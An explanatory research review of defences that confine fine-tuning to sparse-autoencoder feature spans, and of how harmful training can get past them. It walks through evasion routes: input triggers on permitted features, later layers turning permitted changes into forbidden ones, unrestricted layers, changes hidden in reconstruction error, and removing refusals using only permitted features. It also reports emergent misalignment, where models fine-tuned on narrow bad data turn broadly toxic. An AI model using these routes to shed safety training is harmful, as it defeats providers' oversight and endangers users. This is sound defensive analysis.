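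The gains don't come from confining the update to the original subspace, because training turned the span of B away from its starting position by 41° in Gemma-2-2B and 54° in Gemma-2-9B. A direction that turns by 41° has 43% of its squared length outside the original subspace. When Wang and colleagues added their optional penalty, the angle in Gemma-2-2B fell to 10°, but the share of safe answers also fell slightly, from 96.8% to 95.2%. The penalty applies to the whole activation, not just the part the update adds, so this isn't a clean test of a write-side restriction. All the safety training examples were good ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone supplies harmful data.

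### Do real dictionaries contain the right directions?

The monosemanticity assumption requires an SAE to have a feature very close to every concept. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from known ones. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the concepts and built each activation from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

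In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a problem for safety work because the concepts a provider most wants to find, such as steps in making a nerve agent, are probably rare in ordinary text.

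The test was hard because, by the compressed-sensing estimate above, 20 active features out of 3,200 would need about 200 dimensions, twice as many as the test had. Even so, when all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a rival design recovered 3 out of 3,200. So at least in that version, the data contained enough information to recover nearly all the features, and the outcome depended on how the SAE enforced sparsity.

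Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if the SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. That is far looser than SAILS requires. Two unit vectors with a similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart, compared with 0.025 in the worked example. At a distance of 0.63, the SAILS bound doesn't apply for r = 16.

Researchers usually judge SAEs on real activations by indirect tests. To check how much these tests prove, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each decoder direction within 37° of its random starting direction. When a language model described each feature and used the description to predict which passages would activate it, the near-random SAE scored 0.87 and a normal one scored 0.90. The near-random SAE scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out concepts such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing one fact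 about a subject without disturbing others. The gap was somewhat wider for reconstruction, where the near-random SAE explained 79% of the variation and the normal one explained 85%.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. A normal SAE might contain many true features that these tests can't distinguish from random ones. But a provider can't rely on good benchmark scores to show that a dictionary is accurate enough for the guarantee.

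### New combinations of old features

Harmful training data may combine familiar concepts in ways that the SAE's own training data rarely did. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of shift on artificial data with known concepts. For example, concept 1 might always appear alongside concept 2 in training but alongside concept 3 in the test. An SAE can do well in training by responding to concept 2 instead of concept 1, but this mistake shows up in the test.

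SAEs did poorly on the new combinations, although the task was solvable. When the researchers gave a slower algorithm the true dictionary, a simple classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. Giving the same algorithm the SAE's dictionary barely helped, because the SAE's directions were wrong.

A write-side restriction uses the SAE's encoder only to choose the support, so a provider could replace the encoder with a slower and more accurate method. The provider would still have to use the directions in the dictionary, and any error in those directly changes the permitted span.

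Older dictionary-learning methods did better than SAEs on small problems but also failed on large ones. With 5,000 concepts, the directions they learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. On Gemma-2-2B, where the true concepts are unknown, Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks. Classifiers using SAE features averaged 94.6%, those using an older dictionary type 95.8%, and those using the raw activations 95.6%. SAE features therefore keep most of the information these tasks need, but they could do so even if the individual directions were wrong.

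### Why training can settle on the wrong features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical explanation. They prove that when an SAE has more features than the model has concepts, many different dictionaries can give zero loss in a simplified version of the training problem. Some of these dictionaries recover none of the true concepts.

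Training can also get stuck before it reaches zero loss. Tang and colleagues give an example with two concepts and an SAE with two features. The concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE feature responds to both concepts and has the decoder direction (½, ½), while the other never activates. The reconstruction is poor, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stays there.

Suppose the first concept is industrial chemistry and the second is explosives. A provider who looked at the merged feature on ordinary data might see mostly chemistry and permit it. Training could then write along (½, ½), raising explosives as much as chemistry without violating the restriction.

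Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which ties some of the SAE's features to directions that researchers already know. It improved recovery on artificial data and on real networks. Reliable anchors are hard for a provider to find. For safety concepts, one practical source would be the difference between average activations, the direct method that SAILS set out to improve on.

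Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, give conditions under which the dictionary that produces the sparsest descriptions is unique and changes little under noise. Some or all of the original directions can be recovered even if researchers overestimate how many there are. So the failures of current SAEs don't show that the right dictionary is impossible to find, but researchers still need a training method that finds it and a way to check that it has.

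### Concepts that need more than one direction

All of this assumes that each concept has a single direction, but some concepts seem to need several. In the language model Mistral-7B, the months of the year lie on a ring, and moving an activation around it changes which month the model predicts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that an SAE may split such a concept into many features, each covering a small part of it. Of 77 SAE features selected because they responded to the names of months, the 12 that contributed most to the representation supplied only 28% of the activation.

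The reason is geometric. If an SAE can use only one feature at a time to describe a point on a ring, with an error of at most 10%, each feature covers points within 5.7° of its line, so the SAE needs at least 16 features. For an error of at most 1%, it needs 158. If it can use two features at a time, it needs only two in total, because a ring lies in a plane.

Because of splitting, a weight restriction can fail to block a concept even when the provider forbids most of its features. If the provider permits only one of the 16 features, training can write along a single line in the plane. If the provider permits any two, training can write anywhere in the plane, which includes every month, so removing 14 of the 16 does not restrict the concept at all.

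A larger dictionary may make feature splitting worse. Wang and colleagues got 94.6% safe answers on Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 SAE features, compared with 96.8% with 16,000, and they suspect splitting is the cause. Dalili and Mahdavi address splitting with an SAE that learns small subspaces instead of single directions. In tests on GPT-2, it kept families of related concepts together better than ordinary SAEs did but reconstructed activations less accurately.

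### Does a defence need a complete dictionary?

Gaps in the SAE's dictionary matter less for a list of permitted features than for a list of forbidden ones. If the SAE has no feature for nerve agents, a provider can't forbid one by name, but a provider who permits only 100 features for customer service hasn't permitted one either. The write-side restriction is well designed in this respect, because by default it leaves out whatever the SAE missed.

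However, a direction that isn't on the list can still lie at least partly in the span of the permitted features. Those features might be mergers like the one in Tang and colleagues' example, or they might overlap with the missing direction. A provider can check for this in specific cases without trusting the SAE. It could collect examples that do and don't involve a dangerous concept, subtract one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction v, scale v to length 1, and compute ‖Pv‖², the share of v's squared length inside the permitted span.

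This only works for dangers the provider has thought of and can collect examples of. It also gives just one direction per comparison, and a concept such as weapons design probably involves many. Even if v overlaps little with the span, some or all of the concept's other directions could still lie inside it.

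## How can behaviour change while every update stays inside the span?

Suppose a provider has an accurate dictionary and permits a small, sensible set of features. The model's behaviour can still change a great deal, because behaviour also depends on which inputs trigger the permitted features and what the rest of the network does with them.

### An old feature can respond to new inputs

The simplest case is a rank-1 adapter. Its update is ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are single vectors, so for an input x it adds

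ΔW x = (a · x) b.

A write-side restriction limits *b* but leaves *a* unrestricted, so training can still change which inputs activate *b*. For example, a provider might permit a feature for cheerful encouragement because the customer wants a friendly sales assistant. Training could make that feature respond to questions about mixing medicines. The assistant would then cheerfully encourage people to combine medicines, which is a new behaviour that could hurt someone, even though the provider approved the direction.

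In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They trained rank-1 adapters on bad medical advice, and adapters on only 9 layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were enough to produce the effect. Each adapter adds a fixed vector whose strength depends on the input, so a few such vectors can change behaviour broadly.

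It seems to matter that an adapter's effect depends on the input. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* describes extracting fixed vectors from adapters that had made a model misaligned and adding them to the original model, which reproduced only part of the misalignment. Some of the shortfall could have other causes, such as adapters that write along more than one direction.

A permitted feature could also be harmful itself. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares SAE features before and after fine-tuning on data such as insecure code, and identifies several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona. If such a feature were permitted, training could increase its activation on every prompt without violating the restriction.

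Restricting training might make this kind of broad change more likely. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) proposes that a constrained adapter can't easily learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so training changes the model's general personality instead. In tests of LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at around rank 50. This only partly fits the hypothesis, which would predict more misalignment at rank 2, a much tighter constraint. However, an adapter that small may be too weak to learn either the skill or the personality change. A rank limit also differs from a span restriction, because a rank-50 adapter can still use any 50 directions.

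A read-side restriction would close this route, at least for inputs the provider can describe. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, use one to preserve an old ability while a model learns a new task. They run the model on examples of the old ability and find the 16 directions along which each matrix's inputs vary most. With these directions as the columns of Q, the main part of the update is

ΔW = P_U M (I − QQᵀ),

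where training chooses M, and P_U blocks writing along the old matrix's 100 strongest output directions. Any input in the span of Q gives (I − QQᵀ)x = 0, so the update adds nothing. If every adapted matrix has this form and an input stays in the protected span at each of them, its activations don't change anywhere in the model. Real inputs usually lie only partly in those 16 directions, and the full method adds a small extra channel that can still respond.

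Zhou and Xie tested the method by teaching translation to a small model that scored 49.7% in maths. The maths score fell to 47.4% with full fine-tuning and to 48.8% with their method. Their method's translation score was slightly lower, at 0.390 compared with 0.396 for full fine-tuning. They warn that protecting several abilities at once may leave less room for learning.

A defence against unknown triggers would restrict legitimate fine-tuning more. A provider can't collect examples of a trigger that only the attacker knows, so it would have to permit a short list of input directions and block the rest. The customer's model then couldn't learn to respond to anything outside that list, including harmless things like new product names.

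### Later layers can turn a permitted change into a forbidden one

In a toy example, the residual stream has only three numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The provider lets training write along direction 1 but not direction 3. A later unit, which training can't change, computes ReLU(h₁ − 1) and writes the result along direction 3.

Before fine-tuning, h₁ is 0.5 on some input, so the unit is off:

ReLU(0.5 − 1) = 0.

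Fine-tuning then raises h₁ to 2:

ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

The update added 1.5 along direction 1 and nothing along direction 3, so it satisfies the restriction exactly. The model still ends up with a component of 1 along direction 3, which comes from the old unit.

Gradient descent might not find this change from that input alone, because the unit is off at h₁ = 0.5 and passes back no gradient. But if h₁ is above 1 on another training example, the unit does pass back a gradient there, and the resulting updates could also raise h₁ on the first input.

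Real layers have thousands of such units. Suppose three of them compute ReLU(h₁ − 1), ReLU(h₁ − 2) and ReLU(h₁ − 3), and each adds to the layer's output along a different direction. As h₁ rises past 1, 2 and 3, the units turn on one after another, and each moves the output in a new direction. So changes in a later layer's output can span many directions even when the provider permits only one.

The restriction still limits training somewhat. With one restricted matrix, one token and one permitted direction, training can adjust only one number, so it can reach points along that bent line but not every combination of the directions the line passes through. With more permitted features, layers and tokens, training can adjust more numbers.

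Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones to get a misalignment direction. Removing that direction from the residual stream nearly eliminated the bad behaviour, even in models fine-tuned on other data. But they also report a single rank-1 adapter that caused misalignment by writing along a direction whose cosine similarity to the first was only 0.04. The two directions seem to have similar downstream effects.

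A cosine similarity of 0.04 means that only 0.16% of the adapter's squared length lies along the misalignment direction. Blocking direct writes along that direction would have shortened the adapter by less than 0.1%.

One possible remedy is to cap how far an update can move the activation. In the toy example, a cap of 0.5 keeps the unit off when h₁ starts at 0.5, but an input where h₁ starts at 0.9 needs a cap of 0.1. In a real model, some units will almost always be close to their cutoff, so a cap small enough to keep all of them off would probably also prevent nearly all useful learning.

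The provider could instead monitor direction 3 after the later layer and penalise any change there. This requires running the original model alongside the new one during training, and it covers only the directions and inputs that the provider checks.

### Moving one feature moves its neighbours

An SAE's reading of feature j is

fⱼ(h) = ReLU(wⱼ · h + bⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's detector. If training writes t units along a permitted direction d, the reading of an active feature j changes by t(wⱼ · d), as long as the feature stays on. Since features overlap, wⱼ · d is rarely exactly zero. If it is 0.2, then 5 units along d raise feature j by one unit, whether or not j is on the permitted list.

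A provider that looks only at the activation as a whole can easily miss these changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports that activations before and after fine-tuning keep a very high cosine similarity while their SAE features diverge significantly. For example, if an activation of length 100 changes by a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 100/√(100² + 10²) ≈ 0.995, but the same change could raise a feature's reading from 0 to 10.

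Kowsar and colleagues designed their method, Concept-Guided Retention (CGR), around this problem. It adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + λ_conf L_conf + λ_anc L_anc.

The first, the confine term, is the soft penalty on the part of the update outside the chosen features' span. Kowsar and colleagues choose those features by multiplying each feature's activation by the rate at which the task loss changes with it, averaging over the training inputs, and keeping the features with the largest averages (128 for CLIP).

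The second, the anchor term, acts on activations. It uses another 128 features, which respond most strongly to the training inputs but aren't among the task features. Its value is the average squared change in their readings,

L_anc = average of Σⱼ (fⱼ(h_new) − fⱼ(h_old))²,

so training pays a cost whenever fine-tuning moves a feature that it should have left alone.

Proposition 1 concerns the confine term. When training settles, the pull of the task in the forbidden directions must balance the penalty. Setting the gradient of the two terms to zero gives

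(I − P)ΔW = −(1 / 2λ_conf) (I − P)∇L_task.

If the gradient on the right never exceeds size C, the leftover part of the update is at most C / 2λ_conf. Kowsar and colleagues argue that a bounded gradient is plausible because they chose the features that matter most to the task, but they don't prove that it stays bounded.

Proposition 2 concerns the drift, meaning the average squared change that the anchor term measures. For a feature that stays on, the reading changes by exactly wⱼ · ΔWx. For any other feature the change can't be larger than that, because ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Squaring these changes and averaging over inputs gives

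average over features that stay on ≤ drift ≤ average over all anchored features,

where each average is of the sum of (wⱼ · ΔWx)², and the lower one counts only inputs on which a chosen group of features stays on. Hard projection controls neither bound, because training can still scale up the update along a permitted direction that overlaps with an anchored feature's detector.

The proposition assumes that only the last matrix before the SAE changes, so x is the same before and after fine-tuning. In the experiments, earlier layers also change, so the upper bound no longer holds as stated. The negative result still holds, because training that can change many matrices can still change only that one. According to Kowsar and colleagues, CWAC, a method for preserving safety training, is based on a similar but less exact argument that restricting weights alone isn't enough.

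### How well did confinement prevent forgetting?

After fine-tuning CLIP on the aircraft and bird tasks, Kowsar and colleagues measured how well it had retained its earlier abilities by testing it, without further training, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday categories. The original model scored 78.2% on this test.

| Training method | Aircraft accuracy | Retention after aircraft | Bird accuracy | Retention after birds |
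|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 59.3% | 53.1% | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| Starting from SAE directions, no penalty | 59.0% | 50.4% | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| Hard projection only | 57.5% | 43.8% | 74.1% | 57.5% |
| Confine term only | 59.8% | 66.3% | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Anchor term only | 59.2% | 66.2% | 75.6% | 70.6% |
| Hard projection and anchor | 58.4% | 63.8% | 75.2% | 69.4% |
| Full CGR | 60.1% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 73.2% |

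On the aircraft task, retention was more than 9 points lower with hard projection than with ordinary LoRA. So keeping every update inside the span of the task features made the side effects worse, even though the model learned the task slightly less well. Using the two penalties together worked best on both tasks.

Exact confinement may not explain the lower retention, though. In another experiment on the aircraft task, Kowsar and colleagues kept the anchor term on and raised the strength of the confine term from 0.03 to 1.0. The share of the update outside the span fell from 0.26 to nearly zero, but retention stayed between 70.3% and 72.1%. Hard projection with the same anchor gave 63.8%. The update was almost entirely inside the span both under hard projection and at the strongest confine setting, so retention seems to depend on how training confines the update as well as on how much of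 it ends up inside the span.

The anchor seems to keep the anchored features' readings steadier than restricting weights alone can. Those readings drifted by about 0.06 to 0.09 over training in the methods that restrict only weights, compared with about 0.01 under CGR. Runs with more drift also tended to retain less.

On the aircraft task, anchoring all the features outside the task set gave lower retention (66.4%) than anchoring only the chosen 128 (72.0%). Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to dilution by features that matter little. A version that weighted all active features by their activity did as well as the chosen 128.

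The benefit extended beyond these two tasks. Over ten image tasks and four retention tests, average retention rose from 74.1% with ordinary LoRA to 80.2% with CGR, close to the original model's 82.6%. But accuracy fell on some tasks, for example from 89.4% to 85.8% at reading house numbers. Kowsar and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 61.5% to 27.6% with ordinary LoRA and to 43.5% with CGR, a loss of 18 points even with both penalties.

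All of these experiments measure forgetting rather than harm. None of them used harmful training data, and CIFAR-100 tests whether CLIP can still tell a bicycle from a bus. A method that preserves old knowledge well could still let a model learn to comply with dangerous requests.

The geometry also applies to harmful features, because Proposition 2 doesn't depend on what the features mean. If the anchored features represented weapons or deception, training could still move them with updates that stay inside the permitted span. But the rule for choosing anchors would need to change. It picks the features that respond most to the training inputs, and a dangerous feature might hardly respond to those inputs and become active only when the model is in use.

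The provider would therefore need a list of dangerous features and inputs to check them on. This gives up much of the advantage of a permitted list, which excludes even dangers the SAE missed. Choosing permitted features that don't overlap with dangerous ones would avoid this problem, but useful training may need the overlapping features. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, 2026) found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

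### Old features can combine into something new

Suppose the provider permits two features, with strengths h₁ and h₂, and a later unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). If one feature has strength 1 and the other has strength 0, the unit outputs 0. If both have strength 1, it outputs 0.5. The model then does something when both features are active that it doesn't do when only one is.

With 100 permitted features, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. Features for household chemicals, step-by-step instructions and enclosed spaces might each be harmless, so a provider who reviewed them one at a time would have no reason to reject any.

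However, if later layers don't already respond to a particular combination of two features, switching on both may only add their separate effects. Training can sometimes create the missing response. The last matrix of a feed-forward block takes input from thousands of units, many of which already respond to combinations. Under a write-side restriction, training can still make any weighted sum of those units control a permitted feature, so it can build a detector for a new combination from existing units.

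Fine-tuning can change some answers by changing the balance among existing features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes SAE-FT, a method that Kowsar and colleagues summarise as penalising the addition or removal of SAE features. In one example, the original model misclassified a picture of a pirate ship, and the features of a schooner, another kind of sailing ship, ranked too high. After fine-tuning, the schooner features were still present, but the features that distinguish a pirate ship had become stronger, and the model gave the right answer. This is a harmless correction to an image classifier, but changing only the strengths of existing features could also change which of two answers a language model gives.

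To prevent this kind of change, a provider would have to restrict which features can be active together and how strongly. It could penalise combinations that the original model rarely produced, but most of those would be harmless, and some would be what the customer is paying for, such as legal advice in the style of a children's book.

### Unrestricted layers can carry the change

The write-side rule only restricts the layers where the provider applies it, and one unrestricted layer may be enough to produce harmful behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports that adapting a single layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct could lead to toxic or insecure outputs.

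In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested a restriction that applies at only one point in the model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts from 0% to 40%. They then chose 20 SAE features at layer 20 of 32. Pushing any one of these features in one direction could cause misalignment in the original model, and pushing it in the opposite direction could reduce misalignment in the misaligned model. During training, they penalized movement in the direction that caused misalignment.

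This design forbids 20 features and allows all the others, the reverse of a permitted list. With a strong penalty, the misalignment rate fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. A penalty at layer 20 sends no training signal to layers 21–32, which could still adapt around it. When the researchers froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level. The model still learned to give the bad financial advice in its training data, so freezing the later layers had little downside in this case.

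Misalignment gradually returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, even with the later layers frozen. To find the source, they replaced the layer-20 activations with the original model's as the fine-tuned model generated each token. This eliminated the misaligned answers, so the cause was already present by layer 20.

A new search found other features at layer 20 that could also steer the model towards misalignment. Blocking these as well kept the misalignment rate lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that training probably found alternative directions that the penalty didn't cover. They consider it less likely that the main cause was features changing their meaning during training, partly because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well.

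A permitted list would have stopped the restricted matrices from writing directly along those alternatives, but earlier layers might still have reached them indirectly, as in the toy example with h₁ and h₃. So the list would probably make this kind of rerouting harder, though the experiment can't show by how much.

The restriction may also not cover every matrix in a restricted layer. An attention block's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it takes information from. If training changes those matrices, the output weights receive different input and write different vectors into the residual stream, even if the output weights themselves haven't changed.

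The remedy is to apply the rule to every adapted matrix that writes into the stream and freeze everything else, including the query and key matrices. A provider can easily enforce this, but it rules out some of the most common places to put an adapter and requires a reliable dictionary for every layer that training can change. A provider with only one good SAE could train just that layer, but the legitimate task might then be harder to learn.

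### Changes can sit in the reconstruction error

A provider who monitors only SAE features doesn't see changes in the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. The size of this error depends on the data. Kowsar and colleagues found that their SAE explained 87% of the variation on one set of everyday photographs, 66% on pictures of aircraft and only 23% on simple synthetic shapes.

A write-side restriction doesn't avoid this problem, even though it permits only directions from the dictionary. An update can subtract a permitted direction, and an SAE feature can't represent that because its strength can't be negative. Suppose feature 1 has direction d₁ and is inactive, and training adds −2d₁. If the feature's detector is also d₁ with no bias, its reading is ReLU(−2) = 0, the same as before. Ignoring any effect on other features, the reconstruction ĥ stays the same, so the whole change goes into the error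 e. Monitoring the SAE features therefore wouldn't reveal the update, even though it obeys the restriction.

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* provides evidence that fine-tuning leaves information in the error. The study tests whether detectors can identify, from a model's activations, whether a document was in its fine-tuning data. In Pythia, a family of open research models, detectors that used only the reconstruction ĥ lost some of this signal, but detectors that used the error e recovered much of it. The error was more informative than the reconstruction across ten combinations of model and SAE, covering six architecture families. Differences in vector length, document length and word counts didn't explain the result.

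The study shows that a clean set of SAE features is weak evidence that fine-tuning left no other traces in the model. It doesn't test a write-side restriction, and detecting that a model trained on a document doesn't mean the model can recite or use it.

SAE reconstruction error also affects what models do. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) studied the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can't predict. Compared with the rest of the error, this part contained fewer features that the SAE had not yet learned, so a larger dictionary might not capture it. But when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations, it accounted for a proportional share of the rise in prediction loss, which suggests the model was using it.

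Some of what SAEs handle badly may not be sparse. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes adding a 24-dimensional linear path beside an SAE on Gemma-2-2B. This cut the number of features that were active on a large share of inputs by up to 84%, and the remaining features did better on tests of whether each matched a single concept. A provider could monitor those 24 dimensions too, but it wouldn't have a list of recognisable concepts in them to permit or forbid.

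A specialised dictionary would leave a smaller error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on 195,000 clinical question-and-answer examples explained up to 20% more of the variation than general ones. But each domain would need its own dictionary, and a medical dictionary might be least accurate on the non-medical subjects in a poisoned dataset.

The provider could prevent subtraction more directly by putting a ReLU between the reading and writing halves of the adapter, so that it can only add permitted features. The adapter would then no longer be a simple change to W, so the provider couldn't merge it into the old weights. The adapter also couldn't directly weaken a feature, even for a customer who only wanted a less talkative assistant.

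## Does ordinary fine-tuning create new features or reuse old ones?

The case for the restriction depends on a model needing new features to gain a new capability. If ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing features activate, the restriction will barely hinder customers and may not hinder attackers much either. If fine-tuning usually creates new features, the restriction will block more of what both groups want.

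There is evidence for both views, and much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured.

### Old features that respond to new inputs

One way to look for new features is to train an SAE on a pretrained model and then use it on a fine-tuned version. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) did this for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. The SAEs had 65,536 features and were trained only on the pretrained models' activations on ordinary text. They left about 5% more of the variation in activations unexplained when the text was switched to chat conversations. Switching from the pretrained model to its chat version added another 2–3%, less than the change of text did.

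This would be unsurprising if chat training had hardly changed the activations, so Galichin and colleagues looked separately at the roughly 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE captured part of what chat training had changed. Of the features active in at least one of the two models, only 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that old features come to activate on different inputs. But with a ratio as high as 0.7, some of the changes may also be ones that the SAE can't represent.

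They then studied refusal at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then fitted this direction as a weighted sum of the 64 SAE features that responded most selectively to harmful requests. The best fit had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with √(64/2,304) ≈ 0.17 expected from a fit using 64 random directions.

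The rough fit was good enough to control behaviour. When Galichin and colleagues removed the fitted direction from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as when they removed the true direction. They repeated the test with 64 features chosen from the pretrained model's responses to the same requests. Only 5 of these were among the original 64, and removing the direction fitted with the new set left about 70% of answers safe. So the pretrained dictionary already contained features that could control refusal, but the pretrained model mostly didn't use them for harmful requests.

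This is a problem for a provider who permits those features. Let r be the fitted direction, scaled to length 1. Removing r from everything a matrix W writes is the same as making the update

ΔW = −r rᵀW.

Since r is a weighted sum of the 64 features, r = D_S c for some list of weights c, and the update is D_S(−c rᵀW). A write-side restriction allows updates of this form, although Gemma 2's normalisation means that this does not exactly match the experiment. If those 64 features were on the permitted list, an attacker could therefore remove most refusals without using any new direction.

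### How concentrated are the changes?

Fine-tuning also seems to change some features much more than others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths examples and compared its SAE features at layer 25 before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed features to zero reduced maths accuracy much faster than setting random features to zero.

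Zhang and colleagues predicted many of these features without training. They put worked solutions into the original model's prompt and recorded which features shifted. Of the 100 that shifted most, 57 were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. They then used the predicted features to score how strongly fine-tuning would affect other subjects. Across three models, the correlations between these scores and the actual changes in accuracy were above 0.7.

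A provider could use this method to choose a support by showing the frozen model some examples of the task and permitting the features that shift. But this would miss 43 of the 100 most-changed features, and 75% of the change lay outside those 100. The method also can't detect new features because it measures only those the model already has.

Old dictionaries don't always work this well on fine-tuned models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* describes one success and one failure. On a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for maths, the original SAE explained 58% of the variation, compared with 68% on the pretrained model. On a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code, the original SAE's squared error was about 11 times the variation it was supposed to explain.

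The Python training may not have caused all of this, because that model started from Gemma's chat version, whose weights were already unusually far from the pretrained ones. A bad reconstruction also doesn't prove that there are new directions, because an SAE's encoder can encode shifted activations poorly even when a different combination of old features would describe them well.

### Features that appear in only one of two models

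A crosscoder is a kind of SAE trained on two models at once. Each feature has one activation strength shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction in the pretrained model shrinks to zero, fine-tuning appears to have added that feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) applied crosscoders to layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, but most were artefacts. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions, which can push a feature's direction for the pretrained model to zero even when that model has the concept. The crosscoder can also use a different feature for the same concept in each model.

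A crosscoder without that penalty largely avoided both problems and found more features that were genuinely specific to chat, including one that activates on requests for harmful instructions. Minder and colleagues took its 3,176 most chat-specific features, added half of them at a time to the pretrained model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%.

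These results seem to conflict with feature drift, since Galichin and colleagues found old refusal features in the same model two layers later. But if chat training made an old direction activate on harmful requests for the first time, the crosscoder would label it chat-only, because that activation pattern exists only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this case from a new feature.

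A write-side restriction lets a permitted old direction respond to new inputs, but it blocks the part of any new direction that lies outside the permitted span. So we can't tell from the number of chat-specific features how much of chat training the restriction would have blocked.

### Do LoRA adapters write in new directions?

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* examines only the changes an adapter makes to a model's activations. The author trained adapters of rank 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 instruction-following examples, then subtracted the original activations from the adapted ones at six layers and trained new SAEs on the differences. The new SAEs' features had little in common with the 16,384 features in Gemma Scope's dictionaries. On average, a new feature's closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.071, and the main 256-dimensional subspaces of the new and original dictionaries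 were about 74° apart.

The paper presents this as evidence that adapters work in a partly separate subspace, and compares 0.071 with an expected value of about zero for random directions. But zero is the expected value for a single random pair. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions should have a similarity of about 0.067 to the closest of 16,384 other random directions. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces should be about 77° apart on average. So the new SAEs' directions were hardly closer to the old dictionary than random ones would be.

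That could mean the adapters write in unfamiliar directions. It could also mean that many of the new SAEs' features stayed near their random starting values. Comparing two SAEs trained on the original activations would show how much of the mismatch comes from SAE training, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

Gemma Scope's SAEs also reconstructed the differences badly. Their error was 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the difference, so an output of all zeros would have been closer. The new SAEs' error was 0.34 to 0.65 times the size of the difference. However, Gemma Scope's SAEs are designed for whole activations and can't represent the subtraction of an old feature, so they could fail in the same way on an adapter that only turned old features up and down.

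If the added directions lie outside the permitted span, hard projection would delete them. The experiment can't show whether the model would then lose anything it had learned, because the adapted models gave the same answers as the original on test prompts.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for new directions in the weights instead. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. They compared the ten strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix with all the output directions of the original matrix. They called a direction an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every original direction was below a chosen threshold.

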